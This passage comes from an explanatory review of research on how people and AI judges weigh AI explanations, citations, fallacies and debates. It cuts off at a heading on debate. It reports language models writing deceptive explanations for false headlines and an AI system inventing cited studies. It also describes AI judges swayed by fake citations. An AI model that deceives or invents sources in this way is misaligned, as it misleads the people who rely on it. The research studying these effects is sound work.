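Danry and colleagues classified an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee the AI's verdict. For false headlines, people believed the headline less after an invalid deceptive explanation than after a valid one (β = −0.35, p = 0.02). At one point in the preprint, they describe invalid explanations as increasing belief in false headlines, which contradicts the negative coefficient and their own next sentence. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), corrects this to "significantly lower belief ratings". It covers only the 589 people who judged headlines.

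For true headlines, the coefficient was −0.31 (p = 0.13). This is nearly the same as for false headlines but has the opposite meaning, because a deceiver wants people to believe a true headline less. If anything, invalid explanations worked better for true headlines, though the result could be chance. The result for false headlines is also less secure than its p-value suggests, because it depends on the few deceptive explanations written for them and the analysis treated each person's 20 ratings as independent.

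The experiment's materials suggest another reading of the result. One false headline claimed that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and then delete it. The deceptive explanation, which the researchers classified as valid, largely repeated the first part of that claim as fact. Another headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". Its explanation, classified as invalid, described a bus tour with a different name. People who found the second explanation less convincing may have noticed that it was beside the point without analysing its logic.

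The researchers recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments. This would help against explanations like the one about the bus tour, but not against valid explanations with false premises, which anyone can produce by asserting whatever the conclusion needs. Checking a premise requires knowledge or another source. Thinking you have that knowledge may not be enough, since people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline believed it somewhat more after a deceptive explanation. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test were not detectably better protected.

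Trusting the AI was not obviously unreasonable given what participants knew. Someone who assumes that a fact-checking system is usually right should give its verdict some weight. There is also a case for giving a detailed verdict more weight, since this can work with people. If honest people can supply convincing details 90% of the time and liars only 30% of the time, the details have a likelihood ratio of 3. But a language model can invent details as easily as it can report them. If it supplies them 90% of the time whether its verdict is right or wrong, the ratio is 1, and the details are no reason to give the verdict more weight.

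GPT-3 is much weaker than the models people use in 2026, so these effect sizes are a poor guide to the effects of current systems. A better model would probably write fewer explanations that don't support their conclusions, so invalidity would be less useful as a warning sign. It may also make fewer accidental errors, but that doesn't protect against someone who asks it to defend a falsehood.

### When a good explanation is evidence

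Kuhn's distinction between explanation and evidence may be too sharp. In "inference to the best explanation", as Bodlović and Lewiński (2024) describe it, you tentatively conclude that a hypothesis is true if it explains the data best. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, who coined the term, argued in 1965 that all non-deductive reasoning works this way. On his view, the comparison between children with interested and uninterested parents is evidence because parents' interest would explain the difference.

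Kuhn thinks a mechanism only elaborates a theory, since plausible theories can be false and doctors can discover that a drug works before anybody knows why. Baron makes a related objection, that a mechanism can bear on whether a theory is correct. His example is the claim that electromagnetic fields cause cancer. If living tissue contained no particles that respond to magnets, even a statistical link between the fields and cancer would most likely be an artefact.

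The strength of Baron's point depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose scientists can find a plausible mechanism for 95% of true claims about the causes of cancer and 60% of false ones. Finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which is modest support. Failing to find one has a ratio of 0.05 divided by 0.40, which cuts the odds that the claim is true to an eighth of what they were. But almost anyone can think of how bad parents, bad teachers or bad friends might make a child fail. If people can do this for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, a plausible explanation has a ratio of only 1.06. Kuhn is therefore nearly right about the questions she asked, even if mechanisms count for more in physics or medicine.

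An explanation also has to do better than the alternatives to count as evidence. Suppose a study finds that children with uninterested parents fail more often. An evaluator thinks it 35% likely that the parents' lack of interest is the main reason. She gives 30% to poverty, 20% to parents losing interest after their child starts failing, and 15% to something nobody has thought of. Lack of interest is the most likely explanation, but it is still probably wrong, because the alternatives add up to 65%.

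To support her explanation, she needs a finding that is more likely if it is true than if its rivals are. Suppose researchers discover that parents usually lost interest before their child's marks fell. She might put the chance of this at 80% if lack of interest is the main reason, 40% if the main reason is poverty or something unknown, and 10% if failure comes first. Bayes' rule now gives her favoured explanation a probability of 58%.

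If she had ignored the possibility of an unknown cause, the same calculation would have given 67%. That mistake would be a mild case of what philosophers call the bad lot problem, which *On inferring explanations and inference to the best explanation* traces to Bas van Fraassen. The best explanation people have thought of may still be a poor one, and then being the best is hardly a reason to believe it. Nobody can list every possible rival, but an evaluator can at least leave some probability for the ones she has missed.

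Many of Kuhn's interviewees couldn't use this defence, because they had no rival theories to compare. About 60% could think of an alternative to their own theory on a given topic. Some of the rest offered something very close to their own view or said that everybody would agree with them. Those who couldn't think of an alternative were also less likely to give genuine evidence.

Rival explanations are easier to get when a language model writes them. For each headline in the experiment, GPT-3 had written one explanation of why it was true and another of why it was false. GPT-3's ability to explain why a headline was true was therefore no reason to believe the headline, but participants saw only one of the two explanations.

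## Citations in AI answers

A reader who doubts an AI system's explanation can ask for its sources, and many systems now search the web and cite sources in their answers. A citation points to a reason to believe a sentence, such as somebody's report or a set of data, but is not itself a reason. It helps only if the source exists, supports the sentence and is reliable.

Most of a citation's value comes from checking it. Suppose a reader who is 50% confident in a sentence opens its source. If sources support 90% of true sentences and 20% of false ones, finding support has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and should raise her confidence to 82%. Finding none has a ratio of 0.1 divided by 0.8, or an eighth, and should lower it to 11%. But if she doesn't open the source, and the system attaches one to every sentence, true or false, the citation should leave her confidence at 50%.

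A scholar's references can deserve some trust even from readers who don't check them, because a scholar who invents a reference risks her career if anyone looks it up. An AI system has no career to lose, so its unchecked references deserve trust only if somebody has tested how often its references are accurate.

### Trust without checking

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people put ten questions each to ChatGPT-4 in March 2024 and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. The researchers took the citations from a Google search for each finished answer, so even the valid ones weren't what ChatGPT had relied on. For some people, they instead used pages found for other participants' questions.

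Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they included citations, though five citations raised trust no more than one. They also report that random citations raised trust, but less than valid ones did. The evidence is weaker than their statistics suggest, because they treated about 3,000 ratings as independent when they had randomised only 303 people.

People could hover over a citation to see its web address. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 did this at least once, but they checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. Random citations seemed to lose their benefit when people checked them. Answers whose random citations had been checked averaged 7.55 for trust, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be chance. An address can reveal that a page is about something else, but a reader has to open the page to find out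 whether it supports the sentence.

People have sensible views about where citations belong. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (Ando and Harada, 2026), 402 people compared pairs of Wikipedia sentences and chose which one should get a citation. They chose medical sentences more often than any of the seven other kinds, and picked them over vaguely worded sentences 76% of the time.

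### Separating citations from length

Much of the other evidence comes from preference data, which are records of people's choices between two AI answers. Typically, a user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed AI models side by side and votes for one. Developers use these votes to train and rank models, but the votes don't record why the user preferred an answer.

Researchers can estimate which features go with winning. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each AI model a strength and predicts the vote from the differences between the two answers:

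log odds that A wins = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + *c* × (A's citations − B's citations)

The coefficient *c* measures how strongly citations are associated with winning. If the difference in citations is measured in standard deviations, a coefficient of 0.2 means that an answer with one standard deviation more citations than an otherwise evenly matched answer has a 55% chance of winning.

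Longer answers tend to have more citations, so this coefficient can reflect a preference for length. Suppose users care only about length and choose the longer answer 60% of the time. If the longer answer also has more citations in 80 of 100 pairs, users will choose the answer with more citations about 56 times (60% of 80 plus 40% of 20). Adding a term for length to the equation can separate the two effects, because in the other 20 pairs the answer with more citations is shorter and users choose it only 40% of the time. This doesn't control for anything the researchers haven't measured, such as accuracy.

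### What the public and researchers prefer

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from the public between March and May 2025. The 13 competing models included versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and nearly all could search the web. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had an AI model compare each cited page with the claim it was cited for.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, ran a similar analysis on 3,000 votes about answers to questions on scientific literature, written by models released in 2025. Their initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two publications and an hour's training in the task. These are the coefficients from the two platforms:

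| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (including contradicting ones) |

In Search Arena, irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no statistically significant effect, so there is no sign that users penalised them. In SciArena, the number of citations hardly mattered, and irrelevant or contradicting citations hurt an answer about as much as supporting ones helped.

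*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons with a more detailed model that held constant the answers' length, how much of their content was unique and how varied their sources were. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.3). The same increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points (0.1 to 3.5).

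They measured variety by Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each source's share of the citations. Eight citations score 3 if they go to eight different papers, 2 if they go to four papers twice each, and 0 if they all go to one paper. The estimate for citations holds variety constant, and the easiest way to add citations without adding variety is to cite the same papers again, so the researchers who voted may have disliked repetition more than citations. Citing a new source usually raises both the number of citations and their variety. Adding the two estimates suggests that an answer one standard deviation higher on both would be about 1.8 points less likely to win, but one can't tell from the published intervals whether that differs from zero.

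Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a set of 169 comparisons by 31 PhD annotators. The answers came from GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025. An answer lost 6.5 points for more citations, though the interval almost reached zero, and gained 11.7 for more variety. Some answers had a numbered citation with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that no sentence cited. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's result by 10.1 points. That penalty seems sensible, since a mismatch suggests carelessness or an invented source. But readers can spot a mismatch without opening any source, so the penalty doesn't show that the annotators checked whether the sources supported the text.

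### Why the results differ

The choice of statistical model explains part of the disagreement. When two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the coefficient for number of citations is worth about 5 points in Search Arena and 1 point in Zhao and colleagues' analysis of SciArena. Hou and colleagues, also using SciArena data, got −3.5 points, so the change from slightly positive to negative probably comes mostly from differences in what the two analyses held constant. The drop from 5 points to 1 has to be explained differently. For Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues seem to have estimated the effects of citations and length separately. If so, their 5 points may include some of their users' stronger preference for longer answers.

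The results for irrelevant citations are harder to attribute to statistical methods, because the two teams used similar ones. A preference for longer answers could have raised Search Arena's coefficients for both supporting and irrelevant citations, since an answer that makes more claims has room for more citations of every kind. But it wouldn't obviously make them nearly equal. The two coefficients differed by only 0.02 in Search Arena, compared with 0.31 in SciArena.

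Expertise is a plausible reason. A researcher who asks about her own field may recognise a cited paper from its authors and year, and know without opening it that it is about something else. Few people could do that with an unfamiliar web page. The two platforms also set different tasks. In SciArena, both models wrote from the same 30 retrieved passages, so an answer with more citations didn't rest on a wider search, whereas in Search Arena it might have. A version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that took in more search results cited more sources and won 64% of its contests, compared with 58% for a version that took in fewer. The Bradley–Terry model allows for such differences between models, but a user might still reasonably treat many citations as a sign of thorough research.

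Access to the sources probably matters less than whether people consult them. Hou and colleagues note that the annotators in both of their data sets could consult the cited sources, but Search Arena users could also have looked up the web pages cited in their answers. None of the three analyses measures how often people consulted the sources. A better test would give researchers and laypeople the same answers, add or remove citations at random, and record which sources each person opened.

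It is also debatable whether Search Arena's users made a mistake. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one, and a user may like extra links because they are worth reading, even if they don't support the sentence beside them. But an irrelevant page is no evidence for that sentence, so anyone who uses these votes to measure how well answers support their claims will wrongly count such pages as support.

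### Invented references

*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an essay experiment in which some readers gave credit to sources that didn't exist. The researchers asked 129 students in Shenzhen to rate the logical argument in two passages about family education and children's critical thinking. A student wrote one passage. Wenxin Yiyan, an AI system from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote the other and cited studies that it had made up.

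Seventy students rated the human passage higher, 33 rated the AI passage higher, and 26 rated them equally. Those who preferred the AI passage praised its concrete evidence and the studies it cited, but Cun and colleagues don't count how many gave this reason. Students who preferred the human passage complained that the AI one lacked evidence. The experiment used only one pair of passages, so it shows that invented references can impress readers but not how often they do.

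It is usually reasonable to assume that a classmate's references are real, particularly during a class exercise with little time to check. The assumption is riskier with AI writing, and about nine in ten of the students correctly picked out the AI passage when asked. A half-hour lecture on logical argument beforehand made no detectable difference to how students rated that passage. Such a lecture can help readers see whether evidence would support a claim, but they need to look up the reference to learn whether the evidence exists.

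### AI judges and fake authority

Developers also use AI models to judge answers, because this is cheaper than asking people. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested six such judges for authority bias, the tendency to find a statement more credible because it appears to have an authority behind it. They had each judge compare pairs of answers, then added a fake citation to one answer and asked again. To see how often verdicts changed anyway, they also repeated comparisons without altering anything. These are the percentages of verdicts that stayed the same:

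| Judge | Nothing changed | Fake citation added |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 91 | 66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 79 |
| GLM-4 | 88 | 80 |
| Claude 3.5 | 92 | 87 |
| Qwen2 | 90 | 78 |

The fake citation clearly affected ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Qwen2. For GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5, the drop is small enough to be chance, since each figure in the last column comes from only 150 comparisons. The percentages also count changes in either direction, so they don't show how often a judge switched to the answer with the fake citation. In one example from Ye and colleagues, though, the judge gave the citations as a reason for its choice. Fake books and quotations swayed the judges more than fake web addresses did.

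Hou and colleagues tested four newer AI judges, from 2024 and 2025, on the same comparisons that people had judged. All four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and none could open the cited sources. In SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points with Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge answers, and by 2.1 points with Llama, but made no significant difference with Gemma or Qwen. All four favoured varied sources more strongly than the human researchers did. In ResearchQA, however, they did not show the human annotators' strong dislike of mismatched citations.

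Hou and colleagues also altered the reference list of one answer without changing its text. The judges were 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer that answer when its references had wrong years or titles with scrambled words. Swapping the web addresses among the references, which would send a reader to the wrong page, lowered the preference by only 2 to 4 points, and for two of the judges that drop could be chance. Wrong past years lowered it more than future years did, even though a future publication year is impossible. Perhaps the past years made the sources look out of date.

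The judges were therefore sensitive to changes in the references, but Hou and colleagues leave open to what extent the judges were assessing the references' validity. They recommend giving AI judges tools to read the cited documents, so that a judge could check whether a source supports the sentence instead of guessing from the reference list.

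## Fallacies labelled as human or AI writing

A label saying that a person or an AI system wrote an argument can strongly affect how people judge informal fallacies, which are common patterns of argument, such as the slippery slope, that textbooks class as bad reasoning. Yet the label has no bearing on whether the argument's reasons support its conclusion, and unlike a citation, it gives readers no source to check.

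### The same comments under five labels

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate the reasoning in 32 comments on news stories, from 1 (not at all logically accurate) to 5 (completely logically accurate). Half of the comments contained a fallacy, with two examples of each of eight kinds. The stories were about fairly neutral topics, such as digital rights and culture. The researchers randomly divided people into five groups. They told four of the groups who had written the comments, and told the fifth nothing. In fact, people had written all of the comments with help from GPT-4. These are the average ratings:

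| Stated author | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human help | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI help | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

Because people were assigned to groups at random and the comments were identical, the labels must have caused the large differences in the third column. People rated fallacies higher when they thought a person was mainly responsible, rather than rating AI writing lower, since the AI label made no detectable difference compared with no label. Many took "human with AI help" to mean a person's ideas polished by AI, and "AI with human help" to mean AI's ideas checked by a person, which probably explains why the two mixed labels had such different effects. The results were much the same among the 415 people who could later identify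 their label. People were about equally confident in their ratings whichever label they saw, so their confidence didn't indicate that the label had influenced them.

Nahar and colleagues put the same questions to three AI models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models rated comments slightly higher when they were labelled "human" than when they were labelled "AI", by about 0.3 points for sound comments and 0.1 for fallacious ones, but no two labels differed significantly. Ratings varied more between models than between labels. Claude was the strictest, with averages of 2.85 for sound comments and 2.19 for fallacious ones. GPT-5.2 rated fallacious comments highest, at 2.68, and Gemini best distinguished them from sound ones.

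The models were therefore steadier than people, but not clearly better judges than people who saw no label. Without a label, the gap between sound and fallacious comments was 1.47 points for people and 1.34 for Gemini in the main analysis. Gemini's gap was 1.90 in the plain averages in an appendix, so the comparison depends on which figures are used.

### Less scrutiny or a different standard

In the belief bias experiments, people mostly seemed to apply a lower standard to arguments for conclusions they believed. If they had done the same for comments labelled as human, their ratings of sound comments should have risen too, and averages below 4 left room for that. Those ratings didn't rise, so people apparently became worse at telling good arguments from bad ones.

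Nahar and colleagues suggest that people examined the comments less closely when the label reassured them. The two groups with mainly human authors spent about 25 minutes on the comments and the others about 28, or six seconds more per comment. If people accept a comment unless they notice something wrong with it, checking less would lead them to accept more fallacies without changing how they judge sound comments. But the higher ratings could also explain the shorter time, since someone who sees nothing wrong with a comment has less to think about.

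The label might instead have changed the standard people applied. A reader might assume that a human commenter has reasons she didn't bother to spell out, and supply the missing premise for her, as with the weight-loss pill that Dr. Oz recommends. Or the reader might judge her by the standards of casual conversation. Sound comments don't need this charity, so this explanation also predicts that the human label would raise ratings only for fallacies. People said they trusted the human commenter more than the AI one (3.69 against 2.93 out of 5), but they said so after rating the comments, so they may have trusted the commenter because the reasoning had seemed good.

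Neither explanation easily accounts for the group with no label, which was as strict as the AI group. People might normally assume that a person wrote an unlabelled comment under a news story. Perhaps many in this group suspected AI, or not being told who wrote the comment made them wary.

A method from an experiment on slippery slopes could help test whether authorship labels reduce readers' scrutiny of an argument or change the norm they judge it by. According to PsyPost's *Conservatives are more prone to slippery slope thinking*, researchers told some participants to think carefully and made them wait ten seconds before rating an argument's logic. A forced delay should shrink the labels' effect if they reduce scrutiny, but leave most of it if they change the norm.

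### One clean trial or fifty

A high rating for a fallacy is a mistake only if the argument really is bad. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, argue that the strength of the traditional fallacies varies with their content. Even a valid argument can be useless. *Rational argument, rational inference* points out that "God exists, because God exists" is valid but could never convince anyone who doubted the conclusion.

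An argument from ignorance can be weak or strong depending on its content. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of being toxic. A small trial finds side effects 20% of the time if the drug is toxic and falsely reports them 5% of the time if it is safe. A clean result is 95% likely for a safe drug and 80% likely for a toxic one, a likelihood ratio of about 1.19 in favour of safety. One clean trial should therefore raise the probability that the drug is safe from 50% to only 54%. But if fifty independent trials are all clean, the ratios multiply to about 5,400, and the probability rises above 99.9%.

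The quality of the trials matters as well as their number. If a trial would catch a toxic drug 90% of the time, one clean result has a ratio of 9.5 and raises the probability of safety to 90%, as about thirteen clean results from the small trials would. The small trials might also all miss the same harms. If 10% of toxic drugs do harm only after decades, and no trial lasts that long, even fifty clean results have a ratio of about 10, and the probability of safety can't get much above 91%.

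The same numbers show why evidence of harm is usually stronger than a lack of evidence. One small trial that finds side effects has a ratio of 0.20 divided by 0.05, or 4, so it should raise the probability that the drug is toxic to 80%. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, show that, starting from even odds, a positive result from a test that does better than guessing is stronger evidence than a negative one whenever the test gives false alarms less often than it misses real effects.

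The classic textbook example of an argument from ignorance is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. The lack of proof is almost no evidence for ghosts, because proving that there are none would be very hard even if there were none. But an argument with the same structure can be good. If you ask whether Smith is coming to the staff picnic, the organiser might answer that he hasn't said he isn't. This is no evidence either way if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if 90% of those who aren't coming have already said so, Smith's silence is ten times as likely if he is coming as if he isn't (a likelihood ratio of 10).

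Some philosophers instead fault the arguer's conduct. They hold that anyone who makes a claim must give reasons for it, and that saying "nobody has disproved it" wrongly shifts the burden of proof to the other side. Hahn and colleagues reply that this assumes what it should explain. If the lack of disproof is a good reason, as it is when fifty trials of a drug have found no problems, the speaker has already met the burden. Their reply seems right about how strong an argument is, though a debate can still go wrong in other ways, such as when one side won't let the other speak.

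### Whether people notice the difference

People find stronger versions of these arguments more convincing. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, found that fifty studies convinced people more than one, and that positive arguments convinced them more than negative ones. In an experiment with 73 people, Hahn and colleagues then varied the source of the evidence in short dialogues on subjects such as privatising public transport. Participants rated how convinced the listener should be from 0 to 10, averaging 5.58 for reliable sources and 3.21 for unreliable ones. Positive arguments again rated higher than negative ones, but only slightly, with averages of 4.53 and 4.27.

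In a second experiment, 72 students rated arguments with the same structure as the one about ghosts, giving them an average of 3.36 across four topics. But they gave an average of 6.16 to the argument that a book was on the library shelf because the catalogue didn't say otherwise. The higher rating makes sense if catalogues usually record which books are out.

*Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) tested how the number of experiments cited and the reliability of the source affected how convincing 97 sixth-form students found an argument. In one dialogue, Dave says that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects. He read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". Students were more convinced by fifty experiments and by *Science*, and the number of experiments mattered more when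 the source was reliable. The model of source reliability predicts this interaction, because a report of fifty experiments is weak evidence if the experiments may not exist.

Slippery slope arguments vary in strength. If a first step leads to disaster through three further stages, each 80% likely given the one before, the chance of disaster is 51%. If each stage is only 20% likely, the chance is 0.8%. Even a 0.8% chance might be a good reason not to take the first step if the disaster is terrible enough and the step brings little benefit. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) gives one reason some slopes are real. Accepting one case can change where people draw the boundary of a category, and this is more likely to let in another case if the two are similar. In *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025), people endorsed slippery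 slope arguments more when they thought the steps were probable and when the start and end of the slope had more in common.

Even the strength of a "Hitler did it too" argument can be measured. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes a 2012 experiment in which people rated five such arguments, for example that a transport policy was bad because Hitler had adopted it. They then estimated the share of all good policies and the share of all bad policies that Hitler had been responsible for. Applying Bayes' rule to those estimates predicted 92% of the variance in the average ratings, though this is less impressive than it sounds because there were only five averages to predict. These experiments show that people adjust their ratings in the right direction, but are weaker evidence that they adjust them by the right amount.

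### Which of the eight are fallacies

The comments in the study of authorship labels came from a collection that Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) describe in *CoCoLoFa*. They paid people to write comments containing an assigned fallacy, or none. The table below paraphrases the definitions and adds circumstances in which a Bayesian could find each pattern persuasive:

| Fallacy | Pattern | When it gives real support |
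|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | An expert says so | The expert is usually right about such things |
| Appeal to majority | Most people believe it | They found out independently |
| Hasty generalisation | A few cases suggest it | Such cases vary little |
| Appeal to tradition | People have long done it | Harmful customs of this kind die out |
| Appeal to nature | It is natural, so it is good | Natural things of this kind are mostly safe |
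| Appeal to worse problems | Another case is much worse or better | The two compete for the same money |
| Slippery slope | A small step leads to disaster through unlikely stages | The stages are likelier than they look |
| False dilemma | It must be one of two options, though others exist | The other options are very unlikely |

A Bayesian would object most to the label "appeal to authority". The definition covers a claim supported only by the word of "a valid authority or expert on the issue", and the example is the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins saying that evolution is true. The accompanying explanation is correct that Dawkins's word doesn't make it true, but an expert's word can still be good evidence for a claim. The same objection applies to the label "appeal to majority".

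Disputes over hasty generalisations and appeals to tradition or nature would be about particular comments. A few cases justify a small change of mind, so generalising from them is a mistake only when the conclusion is too firm. Nahar and colleagues illustrate the appeal to tradition with a comment arguing that fear of snakes has saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. If that fear has saved many lives, that is a fairly good reason to keep the tradition.

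The definitions of the slippery slope and the false dilemma are less open to dispute because they already include the flaw in the argument. An argument whose predicted steps are likely doesn't fit the definition of a slippery slope. Appeals to worse problems are also usually weak, since the existence of a worse policy doesn't make a bad one acceptable.

Experts disagree about these labels too. Yeh and colleagues had two people with doctorates in linguistics label 237 of the comments, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.74 for appeals to worse problems and 0.68 for slippery slopes, but only 0.28 for comments with no fallacy, 0.27 for false dilemmas and 0.21 for hasty generalisations. Most disagreements were about whether a comment was fallacious at all.

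Hasty generalisations and false dilemmas were also the fallacies that participants in the labelling study tended to rate highest. Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that people find them harder to detect. But if experts can't agree that such comments are fallacious, some of the comments may not be very bad arguments.

### Why the label effect survives

These disputes affect which group was wrong, but the labels changed the ratings either way. If many of the supposed fallacies gave decent support for their conclusions, the people who thought a human wrote them might have been about right, and everyone else too harsh. But the same set of comments can't deserve average reasoning scores of both 2.40 and 3.35, so at least one group misjudged them by any standard that ignores who wrote them.

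The best defence of the participants is that the author can matter under a Bayesian norm. Someone who thinks that AI systems invent facts could reasonably doubt that the expert in an AI-written comment said what the comment reports. But participants had to rate the comment's logic, which doesn't depend on whether the expert exists.

The pattern of ratings also doesn't fit this defence. In the experiment with Dave's drug, a trusted source increased the difference between strong and weak evidence, whereas labelling comments as human reduced the difference between sound and fallacious ones by more than two thirds. If people had given comments credit for coming from a reliable human source, they should have given it to the sound comments too.

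Nahar and colleagues compare the eight kinds of fallacy with one another but don't report the label's effect on each, so it is unclear whether the label affects all of them. If the effect were just as large for slippery slopes and appeals to worse problems, where experts mostly agree, disputes about the norm would matter even less.

### Teaching people to spot fallacies

A short lesson can make people better at finding fallacies. Hruschka and Appel (2023), in *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news*, gave 116 German undergraduates about half an hour of reading and exercises. Half learned about five fallacies, including the slippery slope, and questions to ask when they suspected one. The rest learned about fake news. Before the lesson, only 3 of the 58 students in the fallacy group recognised that all five sample arguments were fallacious. About a week afterwards,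 the fallacy group scored about one standard deviation higher than the fake news group on a test of spotting and explaining fallacies.

The test included twelve fallacious arguments and three sound ones, but only answers about the fallacious ones counted. A student who called every argument fallacious would have got full marks for spotting fallacies. Half of the score depended on explaining what was wrong, which takes more than suspicion, so the students probably learned something. But the scores don't measure whether they became more likely to reject sound arguments.

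The two groups were equally good at telling real news from fake. Every student had one of the two lessons, so both lessons may have helped, or neither. Students with higher fallacy scores tended to do better on the news task (a correlation of 0.37), but some students may just be better at both tasks.

If Hahn and Oaksford are right, teaching people to reject arguments because of their form could do harm. A student who has learned that arguments from ignorance are fallacies might dismiss fifty trials that found no side effects from a drug. A fairer test would pair a strong argument of each kind with a weak one, such as one based on fifty trials with one based on a single trial, and give credit only for telling them apart.

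Training might also do little to reduce the effect of authorship labels. People who saw no label distinguished sound comments from fallacious ones fairly well without a lesson, and a person who stops looking for flaws when she sees the word "human" won't use what she has learned. Hiding the author would be simpler. Nahar and colleagues doubt that this would work on social media, because 461 of their 505 participants ranked comments with no stated source as their least preferred. But an organisation that pays people to rate arguments can still leave the labels off.

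## People judging arguments made by AI systems

Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works badly once the answers are too hard for the raters to check. As one remedy, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two systems to argue for different answers to a question in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each can improve its chances by pointing out the other's mistakes.

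### Why debate might favour the truth

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, hope that the best way for an AI system to win a debate is to give true and useful answers. In their example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, the second wins. The traveller might never have thought of the passport, but she can follow the exchange. She also doesn't need to hear every possible argument, because a skilled debater with a better objection to Bali would have used it.

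Irving and Askell also built a game to show why a lie might be harder to defend than the truth. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. One player tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. Both can say anything and draw rectangles on the picture, but at the end each may reveal one pixel, which can't be faked. A liar can pass off part of a dog's floppy ear as a cat's pointed one, but then has to lie about what surrounds the ear. The honest player can narrow the dispute to smaller and smaller areas until a single pixel settles it. Honest players won most of the informal games, but Irving and Askell were cautious about this result because people may be worse liars than AI systems.

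Irving and Askell mainly asked whether people are good enough to judge debates between AI systems. Debate could improve the verdicts of a judge who drops a bias once somebody points it out, but a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would reward debaters for confirming it. Debate might therefore help judges above some threshold of ability and make the rest worse, although Irving and Askell call this only an intuition and don't know which side of the threshold most people are on. In one informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson. The layperson believed the expert who was lying because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest expert never noticed.

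### Tests with and without hidden information

The first encouraging results came from questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debates between people helped judges answer such questions, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same for debates between AI systems. Both compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed every word would be right only 50% of the time, even if the adviser would have chosen the right answer 90% of the time if free to choose. Kenton and colleagues used AI models as judges and found that when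 the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges without a hidden text. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology. One asked whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only explored the idea. People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

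The gain from debate is statistically significant, but it may overstate the effect of debate because the people who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing. Judging from the percentages, there were about 92 of them, so their final score has a margin of error of about 10 points and is not clearly better than guessing or than the score of the people with a single adviser. The evidence for debate is stronger if we include another group, who read a debate before discussing it with others. Across both groups, accuracy after reading the debate was 61%.

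### Altering one side of a debate

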